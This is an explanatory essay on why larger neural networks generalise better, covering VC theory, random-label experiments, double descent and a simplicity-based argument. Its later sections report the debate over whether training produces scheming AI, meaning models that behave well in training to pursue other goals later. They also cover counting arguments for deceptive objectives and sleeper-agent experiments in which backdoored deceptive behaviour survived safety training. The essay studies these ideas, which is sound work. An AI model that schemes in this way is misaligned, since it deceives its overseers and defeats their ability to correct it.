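# Why larger neural networks generalise better: simplicity, computation and the space of algorithms

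## What gets better as networks grow, and when it does not

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear rule to it (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and outputs the result. The weights in these sums make up most of the parameters. The width of a network is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Adding width or depth adds parameters, and "larger" in this literature nearly always means "with more parameters".

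A network starts with random parameters and gets useful ones through training. Training requires examples with known answers, as well as a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each change from a small random batch of examples. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong after training, and test error is the share it gets wrong of examples not used in training. Generalisation means performing well on such unused examples, so test error measures it.

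Researchers have repeatedly found that larger networks have lower test error, even when a smaller network can already fit every training example. Classical statistics suggests that the larger networks should do worse. One proposed explanation is that a larger network can carry out more algorithms, including some that need more computation, and that training picks the simplest one that fits. Rival explanations are based on the geometry of parameter space, the behaviour of gradient descent, or averaging. All of them have to account for a set of experimental findings, mostly from 2016 to 2019, in which larger networks usually, but not always, did better.

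### The classical expectation of overfitting

A network's architecture fixes a model class, the set of all functions that some setting of its parameters can compute. Training picks one of these functions. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard theory of this choice for a philosophical audience. The theory assumes that the training examples and all later examples are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. Each function then has a true risk, the probability that it misclassifies a new draw, and an empirical error, the fraction of the training sample it gets wrong. Only the empirical error can be measured during training, and how well it indicates the true risk depends on how far apart the two can be.

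For a single function picked in advance, the empirical error and the true risk will be close on a large sample, for the same reason that the share of heads in many coin tosses settles near the probability of heads. But training picks the function using the data. Among a great many functions, some will fit the sample by luck, and a procedure that minimises empirical error may well choose one of these. The classical remedy is to require uniform convergence, which means that on a large enough sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has an empirical error within ε of its true risk. A class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, and the sample size required grows with the capacity. For two-way classification, the standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in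 every possible way.

The VC dimension of a neural network rises with the number of parameters. *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* (van Erven, 2026) gives it as roughly proportional to the parameter count for networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, and to the square of the count for networks with the older S-shaped units. Since a guarantee requires about (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε² training examples, it requires far more examples than parameters, but practitioners usually have far fewer.

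A class can also be too limited. If even its best member has a high true risk, no amount of data will help. Statisticians call this shortfall approximation error, and they call the further loss from failing to find the best member estimation error. Enlarging the class lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, so a plot of test error against class size should be U-shaped, with underfitting on the left, overfitting on the right and the best size in between. A model with zero training error should be well up the right-hand side.

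This expectation goes slightly beyond what the theorems behind it prove. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a *guarantee* of generalisation, which must hold even for the worst possible distribution. A rich class can still generalise well on the distributions met in practice. The number of parameters also does not always track capacity. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

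### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the classical account on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They replaced every label with a random one, so that nothing in the images predicted the labels. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing the optimiser or its settings.

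The networks fitted the random labels anyway. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for each training image. On the true labels, with the usual aids to generalisation turned off, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On random labels it again reached 100% on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, which is chance. Training on them took longer by only a small constant factor. The network fitted the training set just as well when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, with more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. As the share of random labels in CIFAR-10 grew, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal and memorising the random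 labels.

The random-label result shows that gradient descent can reach a large class of functions. If it could reach only a small class, its training error on random labels would have stayed high. This rules out the obvious defence of the classical account, which was that the *effective* model class is small because gradient descent only ever reaches a modest, well-behaved part of the huge range of functions a network can express. The main classical tools also fail, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels, so for these networks it is close to its maximum of 1 and gives no useful bound. VC dimension fails for a similar reason. Uniform stability measures how much the trained function changes when one example is replaced. It takes no account of the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random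 ones.

They also tested regularisation, which covers any technique meant to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and data augmentation, which adds cropped or altered copies of the images, together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the generalisation did not depend on them. In most cases the networks could still fit random labels with regularisers on, though AlexNet, an older image network, could not do so with weight decay.

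The same results include a plain network with three layers of 512 units. It had 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than Inception, and both networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. But the plain network's test accuracy was 52.39%, 33 percentage points below Inception's. Neither the parameter count nor the fit to the training data can explain this gap, so something else must lead Inception to a solution that works better on new images. Whatever makes a learner choose one solution over others that fit equally well is called its inductive bias.

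The experiment is consistent with the theorems, which give no guarantees for classes this rich. Sterkenburg and colleagues add a further argument. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of fresh cases. A function that fits its training data exactly has zero empirical error and a true risk of at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data there is. A theory therefore cannot explain generalisation here by showing that the gap is small. Bounds that depend on the particular data, such as those based on how confidently a classifier separates its examples, have not been ruled out.

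### Double descent

Zhang and colleagues compared networks of broadly similar size. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues then varied the size in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They found that test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, and named this pattern double descent. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first becomes able to fit its training data exactly. Models beyond that size are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than the exact fit needs.

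The clearest case is a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second is trained. Training is then linear regression on N random features. With 10,000 training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve while N was small, then rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify digits at all. Beyond the peak, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. In this range, infinitely many settings of the second layer fit the data exactly, so the experimenters chose the minimum-norm solution, the one whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares.

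They also trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer of H units on 4,000 digits. Each image has 784 pixels and there are 10 classes, so the network has (784 + 1)H + (H + 1)10 parameters. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of classes), or about 50 hidden units. Small networks are sensitive to their starting point, so below the threshold the experimenters started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one. With random starting points throughout, the results were noisier, but the double descent was still visible.

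Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, took the question to the architectures that practitioners were using at the time. One was ResNet18, an 18-layer image network built from convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), whose four groups of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters. Others were a five-layer convolutional network with the same widths and a six-layer Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, on translation between languages. They varied k, or in the Transformer the length of the vectors that represent each word, and trained for a very long time: 4,000 epochs with an optimiser called Adam, or 500,000 steps of SGD, for the image networks. In many runs they added label noise, replacing each training label with a random wrong one with a set probability. A summary of their runs looks like this:

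| Dataset | Network and optimiser | Added label noise | Peak in test error as the network grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | none | no (a plateau) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 5% to 20% | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | five-layer convolutional, SGD | none | no |
| CIFAR-10 | five-layer convolutional, SGD | 10% and 20% | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | five-layer convolutional, Adam, no data augmentation | none | yes |
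| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet18, Adam | none, 10% and 20% | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | five-layer convolutional, SGD | none | yes |
| German–English and English–French translation | Transformer, Adam | none | yes |

So a peak can appear without label noise, but on the easier image task the noise usually turns a plateau into a peak. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for difficulty, meaning a mismatch between the true pattern and what the model family can express. OpenAI, where some of the work took place, said in its plain-language summary that the peak is smaller and easy to miss without added noise.

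The most regular finding is the position of the peak. Label noise, data augmentation and extra training examples all make the training set harder to fit, so they move the interpolation threshold, and the peak with it, towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, nearly zero training error (they used a cut-off of 0.1). They conjectured that any change which raises this number lowers test error when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may raise it only when the two are close. They acknowledged that they could not define "well below" and "well above" precisely.

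Experiments confirmed two odd consequences of this. First, a larger training set can hurt performance. For Transformers of intermediate size, going from 4,000 to 18,000 sentence pairs raised the test loss, because the extra data moved the threshold up to their size. Second, longer training can reverse overfitting, since it raises the effective complexity of a fixed network. With label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose, and fell again during a single run.

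"Deep Double Descent" offers an intuition for the peak in test error. At the threshold, in effect only one function in the class fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. Far beyond the threshold, many functions fit, and SGD finds one that absorbs the noise and still does well on new data. The paper leaves open why SGD finds such a function. In its main ResNet18 experiment, the largest network (k = 64) was the standard ResNet18, so anyone using the standard model on this dataset was already past the peak.

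Later work has changed the interpretation of these results more than the results themselves. *Deep Double Descent* cited work by Manfred Opper from 1995 that showed similar behaviour. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) emphasises that the effect is about three decades old and shows it in a linear model as well as a ResNet18, so it cannot be peculiar to deep learning. The same paper notes that formal generalisation bounds follow the curve, and that larger models in the second descent are more compressible at a similar training error, which bears directly on the explanation by simplicity. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) extend the study of the effect to data compression and to models that generate images.

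### Three different claims about size

All the curves above are for a fixed training set and test data from the same source. People who say that larger networks generalise better often mean something else, so it helps to name the different claims.

The fixed-data claim is that, when the training set stays the same, test error falls as networks grow past the interpolation threshold. Double descent is evidence for this claim. The claim is the most puzzling one because every network in the comparison fits the training data perfectly. Better fit therefore cannot explain the improvement, which must come from which exact fit the network learns. Most explanations in this field try to account for that choice. Some say that a larger search space (the set of algorithms that some setting of the parameters can carry out) contains simpler solutions. Others say that the architecture maps most parameter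 settings to simple functions, that well-generalising settings fill most of the space, or that gradient descent favours small parameters. Averaging is another such explanation, but it does not assume a preference for simplicity.

A second claim, the joint-scaling claim, is that loss falls when the model and the dataset grow together, as the scaling laws of large language models describe. This does not depend on exact fits, since a network that has not yet fitted its training data can improve in the ordinary way, by lowering its approximation error. Belkin and colleagues made this point about ImageNet. By their rule of thumb, a network would need around a billion parameters to fit ImageNet's million images in a thousand classes exactly. Many ImageNet models of the time had fewer, and for those the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide. The explanation by simplicity therefore has two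 parts, which apply under different conditions. The first is that a larger network can carry out algorithms that a smaller one cannot, which is relevant to joint scaling whether or not training error reaches zero. The second is that training picks the simplest of several exact fits, which is relevant only where there are several exact fits, or something close to them.

The transfer claim is that larger networks do better on data unlike the training data, such as photographs from another camera or questions on another subject. The experiments above do not test it. The classical theory does not cover it, because that theory assumes that old and new examples come from the same distribution. An explanation based on simplicity could extend to the transfer claim if we also assume that the simple rule behind the training data holds elsewhere. As far as the evidence here goes, arguments from small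 parameters or from averaging concern error on data from the same source. Results that support the fixed-data claim should not count as evidence about transfer.

### When the peak disappears

The fixed-data claim does not depend on a peak in test error, though the two often appear together. When ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 without added noise, test error levelled off near the threshold and then continued to fall. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that networks past the threshold consistently had lower test error than smaller ones before it, even though a peak at the threshold was not universal. The low test error of the largest networks therefore matters more than the peak for explaining why large networks generalise.

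Early stopping, which means ending training when the error on a held-out set no longer improves, usually removes the bump. On Nakkiran and colleagues' account, if stopping early keeps a network from reaching zero training error, its effective complexity stays below the size of the training set, so it never reaches the threshold. They found that double descent often disappeared with the best possible stopping time, although some of the peak remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise. Belkin and colleagues had suggested that the effect had received little attention partly because of early stopping and partly because the peak occupies a narrow range of sizes, so an experimenter who tries only a few widths can miss it.

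Regularisation has a similar effect when its strength suits the problem. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent should no longer be expected with appropriate regularisation, explicit or implicit. They suggest this is one reason it is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and of Transformers for images. Adding some weight decay is not always enough to remove the double descent peak, however. In one of Nakkiran and colleagues' runs, a convolutional network trained with weight decay on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise still showed it.

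Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude more broadly that double descent is an edge case. They argue that practitioners rarely encounter it and that a theory explaining only this curve has little value, but that it can still serve as a stress test for general theories. That seems the right use of it here. A theory of why larger networks generalise better should reproduce the curve, including its disappearance under early stopping. Doing so would not be enough to explain the performance of a large language model, whose training may never come near the threshold.

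The improvement past the threshold can also end. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization in Presence of Label Noise* (2024) describes a "final ascent", in which test error rises again at large widths when the label noise is large enough relative to the number of examples. The best network then has an intermediate width. This is a problem for any argument that a larger search space can only help, because the widest networks fit the noisy training set exactly but generalise worse than the intermediate one.

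### Whether the second descent comes from counting parameters

The horizontal axis of a double descent plot shows the number of parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that much of the surprise comes from this choice of axis. Curth and colleagues re-examined the three experiments in Belkin and colleagues' paper that do not use neural networks, and found that in each, something other than the number of parameters changes exactly where the second descent begins.

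Decision trees show the change clearly. A tree sorts examples into leaves and cannot have more leaves than training examples. Belkin and colleagues added parameters beyond that limit by averaging the outputs of several full-grown trees. The left part of their curve therefore shows single trees getting deeper, and the right part shows an average over more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, test error was U-shaped or fell and levelled off. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, test error fell and never rose. They could move the peak or remove it by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier. A similar experiment with boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, gave the same result.

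Curth and colleagues proved that minimum-norm linear regression on random features, with more features than training examples, amounts to a two-step procedure. The first step condenses all the features into n directions, where n is the number of training examples, without using the labels. The second step fits n coefficients to those directions. Adding features beyond n gives the procedure better directions for describing the inputs, but the number of coefficients fitted to the labels, and so the model's capacity, stays fixed at n. Varying the two steps separately, rather than only the number of features, let them put the peak in test error wherever they liked and even produce several peaks.

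They then replaced the raw count with a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights s(x) depend on the new input x. Their measure is n, the number of training examples, times the average of ‖s(x)‖², the sum of the squared weights, over a chosen set of inputs. For a method that averages the k nearest training examples, it equals n/k, so averaging over more examples counts as using fewer parameters. In the regression experiment, the measure stays at n on the training inputs once the model fits exactly, because the prediction for each training example is then its own label. On new inputs, the measure decreased in all three experiments as the raw count rose past the threshold. Test error plotted against this measure, instead of the raw count, formed a U-shaped curve.

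The benefit of size is still real, since fitting the minimum-norm solution with more random features lowers test error. But models past the threshold are less complex by this measure, which rules out the reading that they generalise well despite being more complex. This fits explanations based on simplicity. The results for trees favour a different explanation, because there the second descent comes from averaging trees, not from finding a single simpler one.

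It is unclear how far the argument extends to deep networks. Curth and colleagues deliberately left them out, and Sterkenburg and colleagues name this as the gap in their criticism. Experiments give some reason to doubt that it extends to them. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width and kept the same training recipe on both sides of the threshold, so their curves contain no visible switch like the one from leaves to trees. Belkin and colleagues did change how they initialised their small network at the threshold, but double descent still appeared without that change. A hidden switch remains possible, since the minimum-norm rule in linear regression was not obvious either. Curth and colleagues suggest looking for one through the known links between random-feature models and two-layer networks, and between SGD and minimum-norm solutions. However, the first layer of a random-feature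 model stays fixed, while training a deep network adjusts every layer.

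## The argument that a larger space of algorithms contains simpler solutions

To explain why the exact fits of larger models do better on new data, Belkin and colleagues guessed that the appropriate inductive bias is a form of Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation compatible with the observations. A larger class of functions contains more exact fits, and some of these may be simpler than any in a smaller class. Nakkiran and colleagues had a similar intuition, but they wrote only that SGD ends up at "good models" and did not claim that these are simple.

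In December 2019 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), turned this guess into an argument about training. His first post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (Hubinger, 2019), starts from Belkin and colleagues' passage. He reasoned that there may be only one realistic way to fit the data at the threshold, so SGD's inductive bias hardly matters there. Past the threshold there are many ways, and the bias decides which one training finds. A larger network can therefore fit even wrong labels in the simplest way available.

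The second post, *Inductive biases stick around* (Hubinger, 2019), followed twelve days later and drew a stronger conclusion, that larger trained networks can be simpler than smaller ones. If larger networks generalise better because they satisfy SGD's inductive bias better, and if that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, then the larger networks must be simpler. Hubinger limited this claim to networks with zero training error and acknowledged that it depends on how simplicity is measured. A larger network is always more complicated by parameter count. He doubted that it would be simpler by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object), since trained weights contain a lot of noise, which takes many bits to write down. He suspected that the larger network would be simpler by a measure of only the "essential complexity", but he did not define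 one.

### The exchange of 2024

The argument returned in 2024, in a dispute over whether future AI systems might scheme, that is, behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith had examined the reasons for expecting this in his report *Scheming AIs*. One is the counting argument that training should be expected to produce a schemer, because a great many goals would give a capable system a reason to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well for their own sake.

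Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody which concludes that training should produce networks that overfit. In the parody, there are "more" overfitting networks because a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. They applied this reasoning to a network that Caballero and colleagues had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 possible functions. The training set of 992 problems rules out most of them, but 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 still fit it perfectly. The network learned to generalise even though the share of these remaining functions that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision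 software to compute.

The essay's second failed prediction concerned network size. A larger network can express more functions, most of which do badly on new data, so the parody implies that larger networks should generalise worse. Belrose and Pope replied that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, adding in a footnote that this holds when the experimenter rescales the random starting weights and the learning rate (the size of each training step) to suit the width. "Never" still looks too strong, because other researchers have found that test error rises at large widths under heavy label noise, though the rescaling might remove that rise.

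Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training networks to do poorly on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. They lay close in parameter space to a network that ordinary SGD had found, which scored 98.5%. So SGD passes over nearby bad solutions. Belrose and Pope concluded that SGD does not sample anything like uniformly from the functions that fit the training data.

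Hubinger agreed that networks do not overfit, but said that the parody counted the wrong things. It should have counted programs, including all the bits that a program leaves free, and on that count simple rules outnumber memorisation. Another participant asked why more parameters would help under this or any other simplicity bias. Hubinger replied that, paradoxically, "larger neural networks are more simplicity-biased". Enlarging a network expands the search space to include algorithms that take more computation. This makes the speed prior (a weighting that penalises computation) less important relative to the simplicity prior. Training still selects the simplest pattern that fits, but from a larger space, so the result generalises better.

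### Four premises

Put together, the posts and the comment give an argument with four premises:

1. A larger network can carry out more algorithms, including some that need more computation.
2. Among the algorithms that fit the training data, training selects by simplicity.
3. The simplest fit in a larger search space is at least as simple as the simplest fit in a smaller one.
4. Simpler fits predict new data better.

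If all four hold, a larger network should do at least as well on new data as a smaller one trained on the same examples. Hubinger also offered a shortcut, assuming a strong form of premise 4 and inferring from the success of larger networks that they must be closer to a simplicity prior. This inference does not independently support premise 2, because it relies on the assumption that only simplicity could explain the success.

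Premise 3 is the only one that can be proved with a pencil. Write F for the set of functions that a small network can compute and G for the set that a large one can. Suppose the large network can do everything the small one can, so that F lies inside G. Then every function in F that fits the training data is also a function in G that fits the training data. Let C(f) be the complexity of a function f, and compare the lowest complexity in each group:

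min C(f) over fits in G ≤ min C(f) over fits in F

The large network can also represent the small network's simplest fit, so its own simplest fit must be at least as simple. Belkin and colleagues' remark about larger classes relies on this reasoning.

G usually contains F. A wider network can copy a narrower one if the weights of its extra units are set to zero. A deeper network can copy a shallower one if its extra layers can pass their inputs through unchanged. Units that replace negative values with zero can do this when their inputs are non-negative.

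The other condition is that C is the same measure for both networks. If each network had its own measure, the small network's simplest fit might have complexity 10 by the small network's measure and 14 by the large one's, while the large network's best alternative might have 12. The large network's simplest fit would then be more complex than the small network's, even though the large network can compute more functions. The proof still works with different measures only if no function becomes more complex when the network grows. The sum of squared parameters meets this condition because the extra weights in the copy are zero. A measure based on the share of parameter settings that compute a function may not meet it, since growth can raise or lower those shares.

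Even with a fixed measure of simplicity, "at least as simple" is a weak result because it allows a tie. Once a network is large enough to carry out the simplest algorithm that fits the data, making it larger cannot provide a simpler one. The result also doesn't establish which of the available algorithms gradient descent will find.

### A network made of bits

In a toy case, suppose a network's parameters are a string of bits, and training picks a string at random from those that fit the data. Two algorithms fit. One is a general rule, which requires 10 particular bits to have the right values. The other is a lookup table that memorises the training answers, which requires 20. In both cases the remaining bits can take any value, and each of these free bits doubles the number of strings that implement the algorithm.

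| Length of the string | Strings for the rule | Strings for the lookup table | Rule to lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 2⁵ = 32 | none | only the rule fits |
| 30 bits | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 60 bits | 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) | 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) | 1,024 to 1 |

The rule has far more strings, as Hubinger said it should. His own version compares a program of n bits with one that needs 2n bits for its logic and m more to determine its output on unseen inputs. The mistake he saw in the parody was to count only the finished programs, which gives one of the shorter kind and 2ᵐ of the longer. If both must fill strings of the same length, 2n + m bits, the shorter program leaves n + m bits free to vary and the longer one only m, so the shorter has 2ⁿ times as many strings. With n = 10, that is the ratio of 1,024 in the toy case.

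But the ratio is the same at 60 bits as at 30, so doubling the size of the network has not made training any more likely to choose the rule. In this model, a larger network can help only by making room for an algorithm that did not fit before. Any such algorithm needs more bits than the smaller network had, so by this count it is never simpler than the algorithms that already fit. For example, going from 15 bits to 30 makes room for the lookup table, which is worse than the rule.

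A larger network can therefore gain a simpler algorithm only if something other than length kept that algorithm out of the smaller one, which is why the clause about computation in premise 1 matters. Suppose that the rule is short to state but takes 40 steps to run, and that a network can run one step for every bit it has. A 30-bit network can use only the lookup table, but a network of 40 bits or more can also run the rule, which is favoured over the table by 1,024 to 1. Test error therefore drops sharply at 40 bits and then stays level. Only the range of available algorithms has changed, and the preference for simplicity is no stronger than before, so on this reading Hubinger's phrase "more simplicity-biased" overstates the change.

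A comment under *Inductive biases stick around* raises a further difficulty. Many algorithms are short because they repeat the same few instructions. An ordinary network uses each weight only once as an input passes through, so it needs a separate set of weights for every repetition, and training has to find each copy independently. Transformers apply the same weights to every word or word fragment in parallel, but within a single pass they do not feed the result back through those weights. Recurrent networks are the exception because they reuse their weights in sequence.

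Suppose, in the toy case, that the rule is a 10-bit step that runs four times, with a separate copy for each run. The rule then fixes 40 bits, so it does not fit in a 30-bit string. It fits in a 60-bit string, but only 2²⁰ strings implement it, compared with 2⁴⁰ for the lookup table, so a random choice among the strings that fit the data will almost certainly be the lookup table. The rule is still the shorter program, and premise 3 still holds if C means program length. Premise 2 fails, because this kind of training favours algorithms according to how many settings implement them, not how short they are as programs. The two measures are most likely to disagree for algorithms that need more computation, and the case for size depends on those algorithms.

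Belrose had a more basic objection to the bit-string model. She argued that treating all strings alike gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs, which is a substantive assumption about what is likely, even if it sounds neutral. Hubinger answered that this weighting follows from his only assumption, that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The toy case supports his derivation, since every extra fixed bit halves the count, but it does not show whether a network's parameters behave like the bits of a program. Belrose saw no reason why they should. Hubinger called this a reasonable first approximation, given that networks generally do not overfit. That is a fair reason to choose the model, but it would be circular to then use the model to explain why networks do not overfit, so premise 2 needs independent evidence.

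### Objections to the posts of 2019

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose question at a conference had prompted the second post, accepted that double descent was real but doubted that it was always present. He therefore distrusted using it to support a conclusion as surprising as "larger models are simpler". Another reader made the same point more sharply, saying that Hubinger had inferred from double descent that large models are simple, but one could just as well start from the premise that they are complex and conclude that something odd was going on in double descent.

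Shah's main objection was that whatever biases SGD towards good solutions acts throughout training and at every network size, including at the threshold. If the bias comes from regularisation, for example, regularisation should also help a network at the threshold, which makes it unclear why that network does so badly. Hubinger replied that the bias acts mainly as a tiebreaker. Training minimises loss, and the bias only decides between solutions with equally low loss. More solutions come within reach as training goes on or as the network grows. At the threshold, the fewest exact fits are within reach, so there are hardly any ties to break. Shah was not persuaded, because the loss usually includes a penalty on large weights from the first step, and a penalty that is part of the loss is not a tiebreaker. A third participant noted that the effect also appears in experiments with no explicit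 penalty. The implicit bias of SGD could be the tiebreaker in those experiments, but they don't show that it works that way.

Shah had himself suggested a mechanism that better explains the threshold. Each training example adds one direction in parameter space along which movement would spoil the fit. When there are as many parameters as examples, movement in any direction would spoil it. Extra parameters add directions along which a regulariser can move the network towards a simpler solution without raising its training error. This is exactly right for linear regression, where such movement ends at the minimum-norm solution. Shah thought it explained double descent over training time poorly, since the number of parameters does not change during a run.

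Hubinger also sketched a Bayesian version, in which a learner scores each hypothesis by its prior probability times its likelihood (how well it accounts for the data). The learner picks the highest-scoring hypothesis from a class that keeps growing. Test error first falls as better-fitting hypotheses enter the class, then rises as the learner fits noise, and falls again as hypotheses with higher prior probability enter. A commenter replied that a Bayesian learner takes the prior into account from the start and may never choose a hypothesis that memorises noise. The second descent would also require the best hypothesis to have been missing from the class until then. Hubinger agreed that this was his model. The bit strings led to the same condition, that the larger class must contain a hypothesis that is both new and simpler.

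One commenter argued that performance in practice improves steadily with size, because early stopping removes the bump. Hubinger agreed, but thought the broader lesson still held that larger models have better inductive biases as well as more room to fit data. The commenter objected to the idea of a sudden change from one benefit to the other, when both could improve performance gradually over the whole range of sizes. The four premises are compatible with gradual improvement, since none of them involves a threshold. A real task may contain many rules of different lengths and running times, which would become available one after another. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence against the argument, and it is only weak evidence for it, because most rival explanations also predict a smooth curve.

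Another reader asked whether Hubinger meant that a person's idea of a dog is simpler than an image classifier's, when it seems clearly richer. Hubinger replied that his claim was about networks trained to zero error on a *fixed* dataset. A brain has learned from far more data than any classifier, so its model of a dog can be more complicated even if the brain is very good at finding simple models. He then edited his post, which had said that larger models generalise better because they are simpler and not because they are more complex. It now says that they can generalise better "not just by fitting the data better, but also by being simpler". The revised claim is easier to defend, and it leaves open how much of the benefit of size comes from simplicity when the data grows as well.

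### What the argument would imply about goals

Hubinger's interest in the subject came from a worry about what large networks learn. His first post connects double descent to mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. He argued that such a network is a simple, compressed way of doing well on many tasks, so a strong simplicity bias would favour it. A preference for simple and fast solutions might also favour a proxy, an objective that is easier to represent than the intended one and matches it only on the training data. These concerns grow with model size if larger networks depend more on simplicity, whereas some people had expected inductive bias to matter less as models and datasets grew.

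One commenter thought this argument switched too quickly between meanings of "simple". In machine learning, the word often means smooth, so that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly, and at other times means having a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. The case for mesa-optimisers depends on description length, so it does not follow if SGD favours smooth functions. Carlsmith likewise called discussions of simplicity in this area "often problematically vague". Belrose and Pope argued that if "simple" means "short in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses", calling scheming simple merely restates that it is likely.

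By 2024, both sides of the debate about deceptive models were citing the absence of overfitting as evidence. Belrose and Pope took it to show that counting arguments fail. Hubinger called it the whole reason to think deception likely, since he considered deception a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data. Carlsmith took a middle position in his reply to Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that successful generalisation shows SGD favours models with some property, with simplicity a leading candidate, but that we must still ask whether schemers have that property.

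Hubinger's calculation uses the same counting as the toy case. It assumes that an aligned and a deceptive system need the same number of bits for their knowledge of the world and for their search procedure, so that only their objectives differ. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. A deceptive system needs *l* bits to have some long-term objective, and *b* more to specify which one. Any choice of those *b* bits will do, so they count as free, and deception has more settings whenever *l* is smaller than *a*, even if *l* + *b* is larger than *a*. With *a* = 12, *l* = 10 and *b* = 5, each particular deceptive objective takes 15 bits, yet deceptive settings outnumber aligned ones by four to one. Hubinger accepted that one could dispute whether *l* is smaller than *a*.

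The ratio here is 2 to the power of (a − l), which does not include the size of the network, so by this count a larger network is no more likely to be deceptive than a smaller one. Size could still matter through computation. Carlsmith thought the extra reasoning a schemer has to do counts against scheming more than a simpler goal counts in its favour. If larger networks penalise computation less, as Hubinger's comment claims, this extra reasoning counts less against scheming as networks grow.

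Hubinger preferred experimental evidence and cited his work on "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to behave badly under certain conditions. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic in the same discussion replied that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether training would produce it unintentionally. Hubinger conceded that "empirically disprove" was perhaps too strong a phrase for the experiment's effect on the opposing view. The difference between small and large models is suggestive, but it does not test the four premises, because nobody in the exchange measured whether the behaviour that survived was the simpler one.

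## What "simple" means, and whether larger trained networks are simpler

The argument from size compares networks by C(f), the complexity of a function f, but Hubinger did not say how to calculate it. Some possible measures apply to the function and others to the parameters that produce it, and the two kinds can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual formal meaning of "simple" in this debate. Choose a programming language U in which one can write any computable function. Then

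K_U(f) = the length in bits of the shortest program p such that U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x.

K_U(f) depends on the language U, but only up to a constant. If an interpreter for another language V takes c bits to write in U, then K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + c for every f. The constant hardly matters for very large objects, but it can exceed the difference in complexity between two short rules, so which rule is simpler may depend on the language. No algorithm can calculate K_U in general, because ruling out a shorter program may require knowing whether that program ever stops. A compression tool gives only an upper bound on K_U.

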